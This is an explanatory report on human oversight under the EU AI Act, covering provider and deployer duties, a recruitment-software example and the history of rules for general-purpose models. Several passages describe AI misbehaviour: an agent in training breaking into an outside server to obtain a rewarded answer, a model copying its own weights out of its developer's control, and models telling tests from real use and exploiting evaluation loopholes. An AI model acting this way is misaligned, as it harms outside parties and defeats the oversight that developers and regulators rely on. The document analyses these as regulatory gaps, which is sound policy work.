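# Human oversight by deployers and the AI risks that arise before or outside deployment

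## Providers, deployers and the stages of an AI model's life

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people can understand what an AI system is doing, monitor it, override it and stop it. The European Union's main law on the subject is the AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps to decide who gets a job, much of the daily oversight falls to the organisation that uses the system, known in the Act as the deployer.

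The arrangement suits a product that one company sells and another uses. Several serious hazards of advanced AI arise in other settings. A model can do harm during training, or while its developer is using it internally before releasing it to customers. It might copy itself onto computers that the developer does not control. Once a developer has published a model for download, anyone who has a copy can run it anywhere. Whether a deployer can help in these settings depends on how the model is developed and who controls it at each stage.

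### From raw data to a trained model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) surveys the science, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. It divides the making of general-purpose AI into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a system, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones. A single general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and summarise a contract, so other companies can build it into many products.

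A model of this kind is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training software sets these weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly. When training ends, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned and are stored as a large computer file. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

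Most of the learning happens in pre-training, when developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute typically grows in proportion to model size multiplied by the number of training examples.

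EU law also uses training compute to classify models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law then treats it as a model with systemic risk, one that could do large-scale damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need just under twelve days to reach 10^25. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. For example, a model that only plays chess is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

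The guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning when the large pre-training run starts. The lifecycle includes everything the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after release. On the Commission's reading, a model is therefore legally relevant for months before it has any customers.

Pre-training yields a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. They may, for example, train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. During reinforcement learning, developers who want a model that can do office work or programming may let it run code and use tools, so that its outputs take effect on real machines.

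Developers have begun to treat this as a separate hazard. OpenAI said in August 2026 that, after a security incident, it had paused frontier models (the most advanced ones) in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, though it admitted that making such documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. OpenAI is describing its own conduct here, but it also said the pause delayed its research at great cost, which firms seldom accept for a risk they think is imaginary.

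Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. The tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

### Use by staff, then release

Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. An AI agent is a system in which the surrounding software lets the model plan, keep notes, browse the web or run programs, so that it can work through many steps towards a goal with little human help. The European Commission says in its FAQ on the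 Act that agents are not a separate legal category and that the ordinary rules for systems and models cover them.

A developer's own staff are often the first to use a new frontier system. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. They expected developers to deploy the most advanced systems internally first, and to keep some of them internal permanently, because a company gains more from a system that speeds up its own research than from one that its rivals can also buy.

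Internal use can reveal faults that testing missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some employees a model built for long-running tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught, and paused access.

A company can release a model to outside users in two main ways. It can keep the weights on computers it owns or rents and let customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The company can then log requests, refuse some of them, alter the model or withdraw it. Alternatively, it can publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it and change it, and the company cannot recall it. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, publishing the weights makes design choices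 from training permanent, and monitoring becomes harder because copies are difficult to trace once versions spread. Users can also remove the safeguards. The framework cites evidence that the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and one without them widens as models get larger.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reduced a model's life to three stages, each with its own protection. During research, the developer contains the model in isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. Once outsiders have access, it adds defences against misuse and misalignment at scale. Another organisation holds the system only in this third stage, after release.

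### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

A staffing agency might rank job applicants with software bought from a vendor that built it on an AI laboratory's general-purpose model. *Article 3* of the Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's updated text, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, for payment or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

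The laboratory is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the ranking system, and the agency is the deployer. The agency is a deployer even though it built none of the technology, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* points out. The applicants are neither providers nor deployers, and neither is a recruiter who uses a chatbot at home for personal purposes.

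The definition of a provider uses the phrases "placing on the market" and "putting into service". "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. Lawyers dispute how these tests treat a model that never leaves its developer, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question.

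The Act's rules for AI systems bind several kinds of company, including importers and distributors, but its rules for general-purpose models bind only the provider. According to the European Commission, an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not the model's provider and need not check that the model complies. Our staffing agency likewise has no duty under the model rules concerning how the laboratory trained the model, and in practice it has no way to find out.

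The deployer must oversee how the system is used. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a recruiter at the agency notices that the software marks down everyone with a career gap, she can disregard its ranking, and her manager can switch the software off.

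### Three conditions for oversight by the deployer

The recruiter can prevent harm because of some facts about her situation that are easy to overlook. A duty of oversight on the deployer works only if:

1. an identifiable deployer exists;
2. the deployer has the means to see what the system does and to stop it;
3. the harm comes through the deployer's use of the system.

The agency can be identified and located, it can see the rankings and stop using them, and an applicant loses the job only if the agency acts on a bad ranking. The table compares the four hazards against the same conditions.

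| Hazard | An identifiable deployer exists | The deployer can see and stop the system | The harm comes through the deployer's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fails: no outside user has the model yet | Fails: only the developer can watch or halt the run | Fails: the harm comes from the training run |
| Internal deployment | Holds: the developer is also the deployer | Holds in principle: the company controls access | Holds: the harm comes through the company's own use |
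| Self-exfiltration (a model copies its own weights out) | Fails for the copy: nobody runs it under their authority | Fails: stopping the original leaves the copy running | Fails: the copy acts outside anyone's authorised use |
| Open-weight diffusion | Partly fails: many users are unknown, and private users fall outside the definition | Partly fails: each user can stop one copy, and nobody can stop them all | Partly fails: the harm often comes through a stranger's use |

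Training meets none of the three conditions because, when the laboratory trains the model, the vendor has not yet written its software and the agency has not yet bought it. A model with tools attached is arguably already a system, which would make the laboratory its deployer during the training run. The laboratory would then be overseeing its own unfinished product, which is the same situation as internal deployment.

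In a case of self-exfiltration, there may well be a deployer at the start. Suppose an agent working for a customer gained access to its own weights and sent them to a rented server. Even if the customer ended the session and the developer shut down the original model, the copy on the server would keep running. How likely this is is a separate question. The table records that the deployer's stop button controls only the original instance, while the hazard comes from the copy.

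Open-weight models are a mixed case. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it for its doctors is an ordinary deployer and can meet every condition. But the hospital's care does not affect a fraudster who downloads the same model, removes the safeguards and uses it to write scam messages. The fraudster can also see and stop what the model does, but doesn't want to stop it. A duty of oversight depends on a deployer who wants to prevent the harm, or at least fears the regulator enough to try.

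These failures mean that the deployer's duty cannot be the only one, though they are not a fault in the duty itself, which nobody designed to govern a training run. Only the provider is present during training, and the provider also decides whether to publish the weights. Oversight at those points must therefore come from the provider or from a public authority with powers over the provider.

Internal deployment is different because the deployer is present and well equipped. A laboratory whose engineers use its newest agent to write code is using an AI system under its own authority, and it probably has better tools for watching and stopping that agent than any customer has. But the provider and deployer are the same company, so there is no outside check. When the staffing agency finds a fault in its software, it has no stake in the vendor's reputation and can complain, cancel the contract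 or go to a regulator. Inside a laboratory, the people who would have to stop the system work for the company that profits from keeping it running. Bengio and colleagues list internally deployed systems among those the public and policymakers know least about. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused its long-running model. The company had seen the failures and cut off access itself, and outsiders know about them from OpenAI's own account.

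## How oversight was assigned to the organisation using the system, 2019–2021

The deployer's duty of oversight began as voluntary advice. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission wanted the group to produce ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group circulated draft guidelines in December 2018, took comments and published the final, non-binding text on 8 April 2019 (Inside Privacy, *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

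### The 2019 guidelines and the 2020 checklist

The experts' aim was "trustworthy" AI, which they defined as lawful, ethical and robust. They set seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page summarises, and put human agency and oversight first. Oversight could take three forms:

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
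- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene while developers are designing the system, and they monitor it once it is running.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide when to use it and whether to use it at all.

At the staffing agency, a recruiter who approves each rejection is "in the loop". A manager who checks the weekly figures and steps in when they look odd is "on the loop". The director who decides whether the agency should use software to rank people is "in command". The experts wrote that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that a system with less human oversight needs more testing and stricter governance.

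Under the guidelines, developers were to apply the seven requirements when designing and building a system, and deployers were to make sure that the systems they used, and the products and services they offered, met those requirements. Oversight was therefore assigned to both, and both were to keep evaluating a system throughout its life. This advice would have covered an agent in training, since human-on-the-loop oversight expressly includes the design stage, but the binding law that followed was narrower.

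After a trial that began in June 2019, the group published its requirements as a self-assessment list, known as ALTAI, in July 2020. Developers and deployers could use it to check their own systems. The questions on oversight included which of the three forms applied, whether the overseers had received specific training, whether there was a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely, and what extra controls existed for systems that learn or act autonomously. No outsider checked the answers, so the list was most useful to organisations that already wanted to behave well. The AI Act later made trained overseers and a stop button legal requirements.

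### The 2021 proposal

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, basing it on EU product-safety law, which covers lifts, toys and medical devices. Under this approach, the law sets out what a product must achieve, and technical standards fill in the detail. The manufacturer shows that its design complies, sometimes with a check by an independent body, and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can then inspect products on the market and order the removal of unsafe ones.

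Nobody can certify a product as safe for every conceivable use, so the proposal relied on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system was high-risk if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose appeared on a list of sensitive uses. Recruitment was on the list from the start. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview still gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example, and in explaining why the law is needed, it mentions that job applicants often cannot find out why a system marked them down.

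The Commission's draft made human oversight a design requirement for high-risk systems in Article 14. It called the deployer the "user" and put the user's duties in Article 29. Users had to follow the instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it seemed dangerous and keep its logs. On human oversight, Article 29 mentioned only the user's discretion in organising the measures that the provider had indicated. It did not separately require users to appoint competent overseers, although a recital, part of the explanatory preamble, said that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. Parliament and the member states wrote that expectation into the article during negotiations, which also produced separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The "user" became the "deployer", and Article 29 became Article 26. The finished Act was signed on 13 June 2024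 and published on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### Articles 14 and 26 as enacted

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This wording comes from the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and the 2021 proposal had a nearly identical phrase. The provider does the design work earlier, but the oversight it must make possible is of a system in use.

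Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise when someone uses the system as intended or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The article stresses risks that persist after the provider has met its other obligations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Human oversight is thus a last layer of protection, which should catch risks that remain despite good engineering.

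The provider can meet the requirement with measures built into the system, with measures that it identifies for the deployer to carry out, or with both. Either way, it has to settle them before the system goes on the market or into service, and they must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The overseer must then be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
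2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The law is stricter about one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

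Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the provider responsible for meeting these requirements. Under Article 26, deployers must appoint competent overseers and support them, use the system as instructed, and monitor how it operates, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. They must also keep any automatically generated logs that are under their control, normally for at least six months.

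Provider and deployer therefore share the duty. The provider makes oversight possible and specifies the measures, while the deployer chooses the people and carries the oversight out, with some freedom over how to organise it. After the sale, Article 72 still requires the provider to collect and review experience from the field, but the person who is supposed to notice a bad output when it occurs works for the deployer.

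### A recruitment tool, step by step

In the staffing agency example, the vendor has stated that the ranking software's intended purpose is to help recruiters draw up shortlists for office and warehouse jobs, so the system is high-risk. During development the vendor builds three oversight measures into the system: a panel showing which parts of a CV raised or lowered the score, a button for moving an applicant up or down, and a switch that returns the agency to manual sorting. In the instructions, the vendor warns that the software is unreliable for unusual careers and gives the deployer a measure to carry out, which is to read a sample of the rejected CVs.

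The agency assigns an experienced recruiter to oversee the software, trains her to use it and tells her in writing that she may overrule it. The agency must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If it also used the software on its own staff, for instance to choose whom to promote, it would have to tell them and their representatives beforehand. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative, so it should not, for example, feed in scanned CVs with half the pages missing.

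A warehouse then asks for a manager, and 400 people apply. Sixty of them have at some point been out of work for a year or more. The software proposes a shortlist of twenty, and none of the sixty is on it. If career gaps made no difference, the shortlist would include three of them on average, and none only about 4% of the time. The result is suspicious but could be chance. The recruiter reads some of the rejected CVs, finds several strong candidates and adds them by hand. When the next two shortlists show the same pattern, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

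She can now protect the applicants in front of her, but other agencies may be using the same software. Her employer has reason to believe that the product creates a risk even when used as instructed, so the employer must stop using it and notify the vendor and the authority. Marking down career gaps could also amount to indirect sex discrimination, because women take more career breaks than men. The Act counts a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a "serious incident" if the system led to it, and a deployer that identifies one must report it immediately, to the vendor first. The vendor can then correct the software for all its customers.

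The scheme suits this case well because the agency meets the three conditions for oversight by a deployer, and other features of the case help. The agency knows the jobs and the applicants better than the vendor does, and it sees enough shortlists to notice a pattern. Days usually pass between a ranking and a rejection, so the recruiter has time to act, and a wrongly rejected applicant can often still get an interview.

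The weak point is the recruiter, who has 400 CVs and one afternoon to review them, and may simply accept the first twenty names. Article 14 requires the vendor to enable her to remain aware of automation bias, but does not require her to resist it. AI governance practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned against treating oversight as a catch-all, since it depends on an overseer with enough knowledge and authority to question the machine. An agency that gives its overseer no time to read CVs will struggle to show that it gave her "the necessary support". But an authority would have to look closely at the agency's working habits to discover that she lacked the time.

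### The same articles applied to an agent in training

Suppose a laboratory is training a general-purpose agent by reinforcement learning. The training software gives programming tasks to thousands of copies of the agent, lets them run commands on isolated machines, and rewards the copies whose code passes the tests. One copy finds a badly configured internet connection and uses it to break into a stranger's server, because the server holds an answer that would earn the reward. The laboratory has not released the agent or decided which products will contain it.

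| Provision | Ranking software at the agency | Agent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6: which systems are high-risk | Sorting job applications is on the list of high-risk uses | The laboratory has specified no use that could be on the list |
| Article 14(1): oversight during use | Use begins with the agency's first shortlist | The agent is under development, and its period of use has not begun |
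| Article 14(3): measures for the deployer | The vendor tells the agency to sample rejected CVs | No deployer exists to carry out such measures |
| Article 14(4): what the overseer must be able to do | The vendor supplies the panel, the button and the off switch with the software | The laboratory has supplied the agent to nobody |
| Article 26(1): following the instructions | The agency has the vendor's instructions | Nobody has written any |
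| Article 26(2): competent overseers | The agency appoints a recruiter | Engineers may watch the run, but no deployer has appointed them |
| Article 26(5): suspending and reporting | The agency tells the vendor and the authority | No deployer exists to suspend use or report |
| Article 26(11): informing the people affected | Applicants learn that the system helps to decide about them | The server's owner is not the subject of any decision that the agent assists |

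Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A training run looks like development, so the exclusion appears to cover it, even though the laboratory is arguably its own deployer during the run and has a stop button. In the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of "putting into service" also requires that the system be supplied "for its intended purpose", and the agent does not have an intended purpose yet.

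Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act, but an agent reaching the open internet, as in the example, probably doesn't count as such testing. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment, with the aim of gathering data on it. The engineers meant to keep the agent inside a simulated environment, and they were not trying to test it on anyone's server.

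The mismatch would remain even if the agent had a high-risk purpose. If the laboratory were training an agent specifically to recruit staff, Article 14 would require it to design the agent so that a future customer could oversee it, but would not require the laboratory to oversee the training run.

The two cases also differ in practice, whatever definition is used. The recruiter can override a ranking because it is a suggestion, whereas the agent's output is a command that the computer carries out at once. By the time an engineer reads the log, the break-in has happened, and reversing it would mean undoing events on someone else's machine. Useful oversight of such a run would have to come beforehand, by isolating the machines, or work automatically and fast enough to block a command.

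The drafters had a sensible reason for starting where they did. A faulty lift in the factory endangers the people who work there, and workplace law protects them, so product law can wait until the lift is for sale. Most AI systems in 2021 also posed little risk to the public during development. An unfinished program for ranking CVs, for example, could not hurt job applicants before anyone used it to rank them. Applying the rules to every experiment would also have burdened universities and small firms for little gain. The argument is much weaker for an agent that can act on outside computers during its own training, because the people at risk then include strangers who have no contract with the laboratory and no reason to know about the training run.

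### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Even the recruiter's legal duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the regulated products they belong to. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates for the deployer's duties.

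Accounts differ on when the postponement was adopted, partly because the procedure had several steps. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. It was published in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

The legislators said they delayed the rules because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers need to show compliance, and member states were behind in setting up their authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the legislators have only gained time. She puts the delay for listed uses at seventeen months, though the dates in the regulation give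 sixteen.

The same regulation weakened a related duty already in force under Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems, but until it applies, the agency has only the weaker duty under Article 4.

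Some systems may stay exempt for longer. If a vendor lawfully put its ranking software on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that software only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same product, so an agency could buy an unchanged version in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to appoint an overseer. How often this happens will depend on how authorities interpret "significant", since vendors seldom leave AI software unchanged for two years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until the new dates, an applicant whom the software has marked down must rely mainly on older law, such as the rules against discrimination and data-protection limits on fully automated decisions.

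## How the EU put duties on model providers, 2021–2024

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the laboratory that trained the model behind our agency's ranking software would have had almost no duties. The vendor would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and the agency would have had to use the software properly. Suppliers of pre-trained models appeared only in a recital, alongside suppliers of data and network services, and they only had to "cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that had duties. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the Commission mostly had in mind models trained for one task, such as classifying images or text. The Commission expected companies with high-risk products to get the information they needed from their suppliers, and it estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

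### Models without a single intended purpose

The proposal classified systems by intended purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. A laboratory that sold its model for "working with text" did not intend it for recruitment, so the model was not high-risk and the laboratory had no duties to job applicants. A vendor that used the model to build software for ranking applicants became the provider of a high-risk system, and had to vouch for training data it had never seen and the robustness of a network it could not inspect. It could ask the laboratory for help, but a small software firm has little leverage over a supplier with thousands of other customers. If the model had learned to mark down career gaps, every recruitment product built on it might inherit the fault, and each vendor would have to discover it separately.

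APIs widened the gap because, as Kutterer notes, they connect model developers directly with end users, with no product company in between. A recruiter could paste forty CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five, although nobody had sold the chatbot as recruitment software. Other dangers would never reach the list of sensitive uses, because no company would advertise such a use. For example, a model that can help someone make a pathogen can do so whatever its provider writes in the instructions.

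### The Council's position, December 2022

The presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, passes to another country every six months. Slovenia's draft of November 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France brought it back in 2022, and the Czech Republic finished the text. National ambassadors approved it unanimously on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted the position on 6 December.

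The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covered any general-purpose system that could be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Providers would have had to meet an adapted form of the high-risk requirements. Wherever those requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, providers were to consider its possible high-risk uses instead. The requirements included Article 14, so providers would have had to design for human oversight without knowing who would oversee the system or which decisions those people would check. These duties would not have applied until the Commission set out the details in an implementing act, a type of secondary law in which the member states have a say. The Commission would have had 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to adopt it.

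A provider was exempt from these duties if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. Kutterer concludes that model providers could have avoided regulation this way, but the exemption was somewhat narrower than that. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, could not rely on it if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and had to act against any misuse it learned of. A laboratory with millions of users would have struggled to claim that none of them would ever use its model for a high-risk purpose such as ranking job applicants.

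A more basic limit was that each duty in the draft depended on a possible use on the high-risk list, such as recruitment, credit or policing. A model that copied itself onto a rented server would not have been doing any of these things. The draft also excluded research and development activity altogether.

### Parliament's foundation-model article, June 2023

Parliament worked more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million users by January 2023. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The position added an Article 28b on "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers coined in 2021. Parliament's definition, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, covered models trained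 on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

The May 2023 draft of the AI Act would have placed duties on providers of foundation models, however the models were later used. Providers would have had to show, through design, testing and analysis, that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks throughout development. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* explains that they would have had to comply before releasing a model, whether on its own or inside a product. The law firm thought that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the law had already applied. According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), companies that only used a foundation model would have had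 no duties under Article 28b, though the high-risk rules could still have applied to them.

Parliament also wanted every company covered by the law to "make every effort" to follow six general principles, starting with human agency and oversight. This would have extended the first requirement of the 2019 guidelines to model developers, although only as an aspiration that would have been hard to enforce. The final Act has no such article.

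### The French, German and Italian paper, November 2023

The Council, Parliament and Commission then had to agree on one text in closed negotiations known as trilogues. In November 2023, weeks before the last round, France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest countries, circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building such models and had lobbied for lighter treatment.

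France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the law should govern applications because the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", according to their paper, quoted by TechInformed. Developers would have published a technical sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of studies on bias, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. A European body would have drawn up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that the proposal would have imposed no sanctions at first.

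This would have required our laboratory to publish a document, while the vendor and the agency kept all their duties under the high-risk rules. The paper also included no way to deal with a laboratory that published the document and ignored everything else, at least until someone introduced penalties.

### The agreement of December 2023

Spain, which held the presidency, drafted a compromise within days. It appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 28 November to the national ambassadors. The compromise adopted Parliament's idea of regulating models directly. It also included the codes of practice that the three governments wanted, through which companies could show that they complied, but the codes supplemented binding duties, which the three governments had opposed.

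The draft had two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it, document it and inform the companies building on it. Providers of models "with systemic risk" would also have to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. A model would fall into the upper tier if it had high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, or a large reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The 10,000 figure also appears in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms.

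The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December. Kutterer, working from a leaked text dated 7 December, found that the compute figure had dropped to 10^25, a tenth of what it had been ten days earlier. The number of business users had become one of several factors for the Commission to weigh. Model evaluation had moved into the upper tier, so providers of smaller general-purpose models had to document any tests but no longer had to run them. All providers still had to keep technical documentation, inform downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The final Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models.

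The final law differs from the November draft in two ways that matter for hazards before release. The draft's risk duty covered risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it, and the final version added risks from development. The draft also required providers to notify the Commission only once a model had crossed the threshold, whereas the final Act can require notice earlier.

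### Article 51 and the 10^25 threshold

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Capabilities are hard to measure, and according to Recital 111, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better after its release. A model is therefore presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, still gives that figure.

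Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate its compute with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the network multiplies by each weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly four more per weight.

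Take two models of about the sizes that Meta reported for its Llama 3 family in 2024:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25 (the Act)? | Above 10^26 (November draft)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |

The larger model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities only because the threshold changed at the last minute. Under the November figure, the four heavier duties would have applied to it only if it qualified by another route. The smaller model is not far below the final threshold and would exceed it if trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, with no added parameters.

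The estimate includes only one pass over the training data and leaves out, for instance, the compute for later reinforcement learning, so a provider close to the 10^25 threshold would need a proper count. The larger model would still be above the threshold even if the estimate were off by a factor of two.

### Why notification can fall due before training ends

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112 of the AI Act explains that a provider can know before training finishes that the model will exceed the threshold, because training a large model takes considerable planning and developers allocate the chips in advance.

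Suppose a laboratory plans to train the 405-billion-parameter model over 80 days at a steady pace and settles the plan on the day the run starts. The model passes 10^25 FLOP on day 21, after about 4.1 trillion tokens. If the two-week notice period started only when the model passed the threshold, as in the November draft, which set a higher threshold, the laboratory could wait until day 35. Under the Act, the period starts when the laboratory knows the model will pass the threshold, so the notice is due two weeks into the run. If the laboratory had settled the plan and reserved the chips a month earlier, the notice could have been due before the run began.

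Early notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prepare for a release and start talking to the provider. According to Recital 112, early notice is especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

The Act does not require the laboratory to wait for permission or to stop training while the Commission reads the notice. The laboratory can argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission can also designate a model for the upper tier if the provider has failed to report it. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only with new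 reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission must publish a list of upper-tier models, subject to business confidentiality.

### Article 55 and the risks in Recital 110

Under the AI Act's *Article 55*, which has applied since 2 August 2025, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
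2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
3. track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate;
4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

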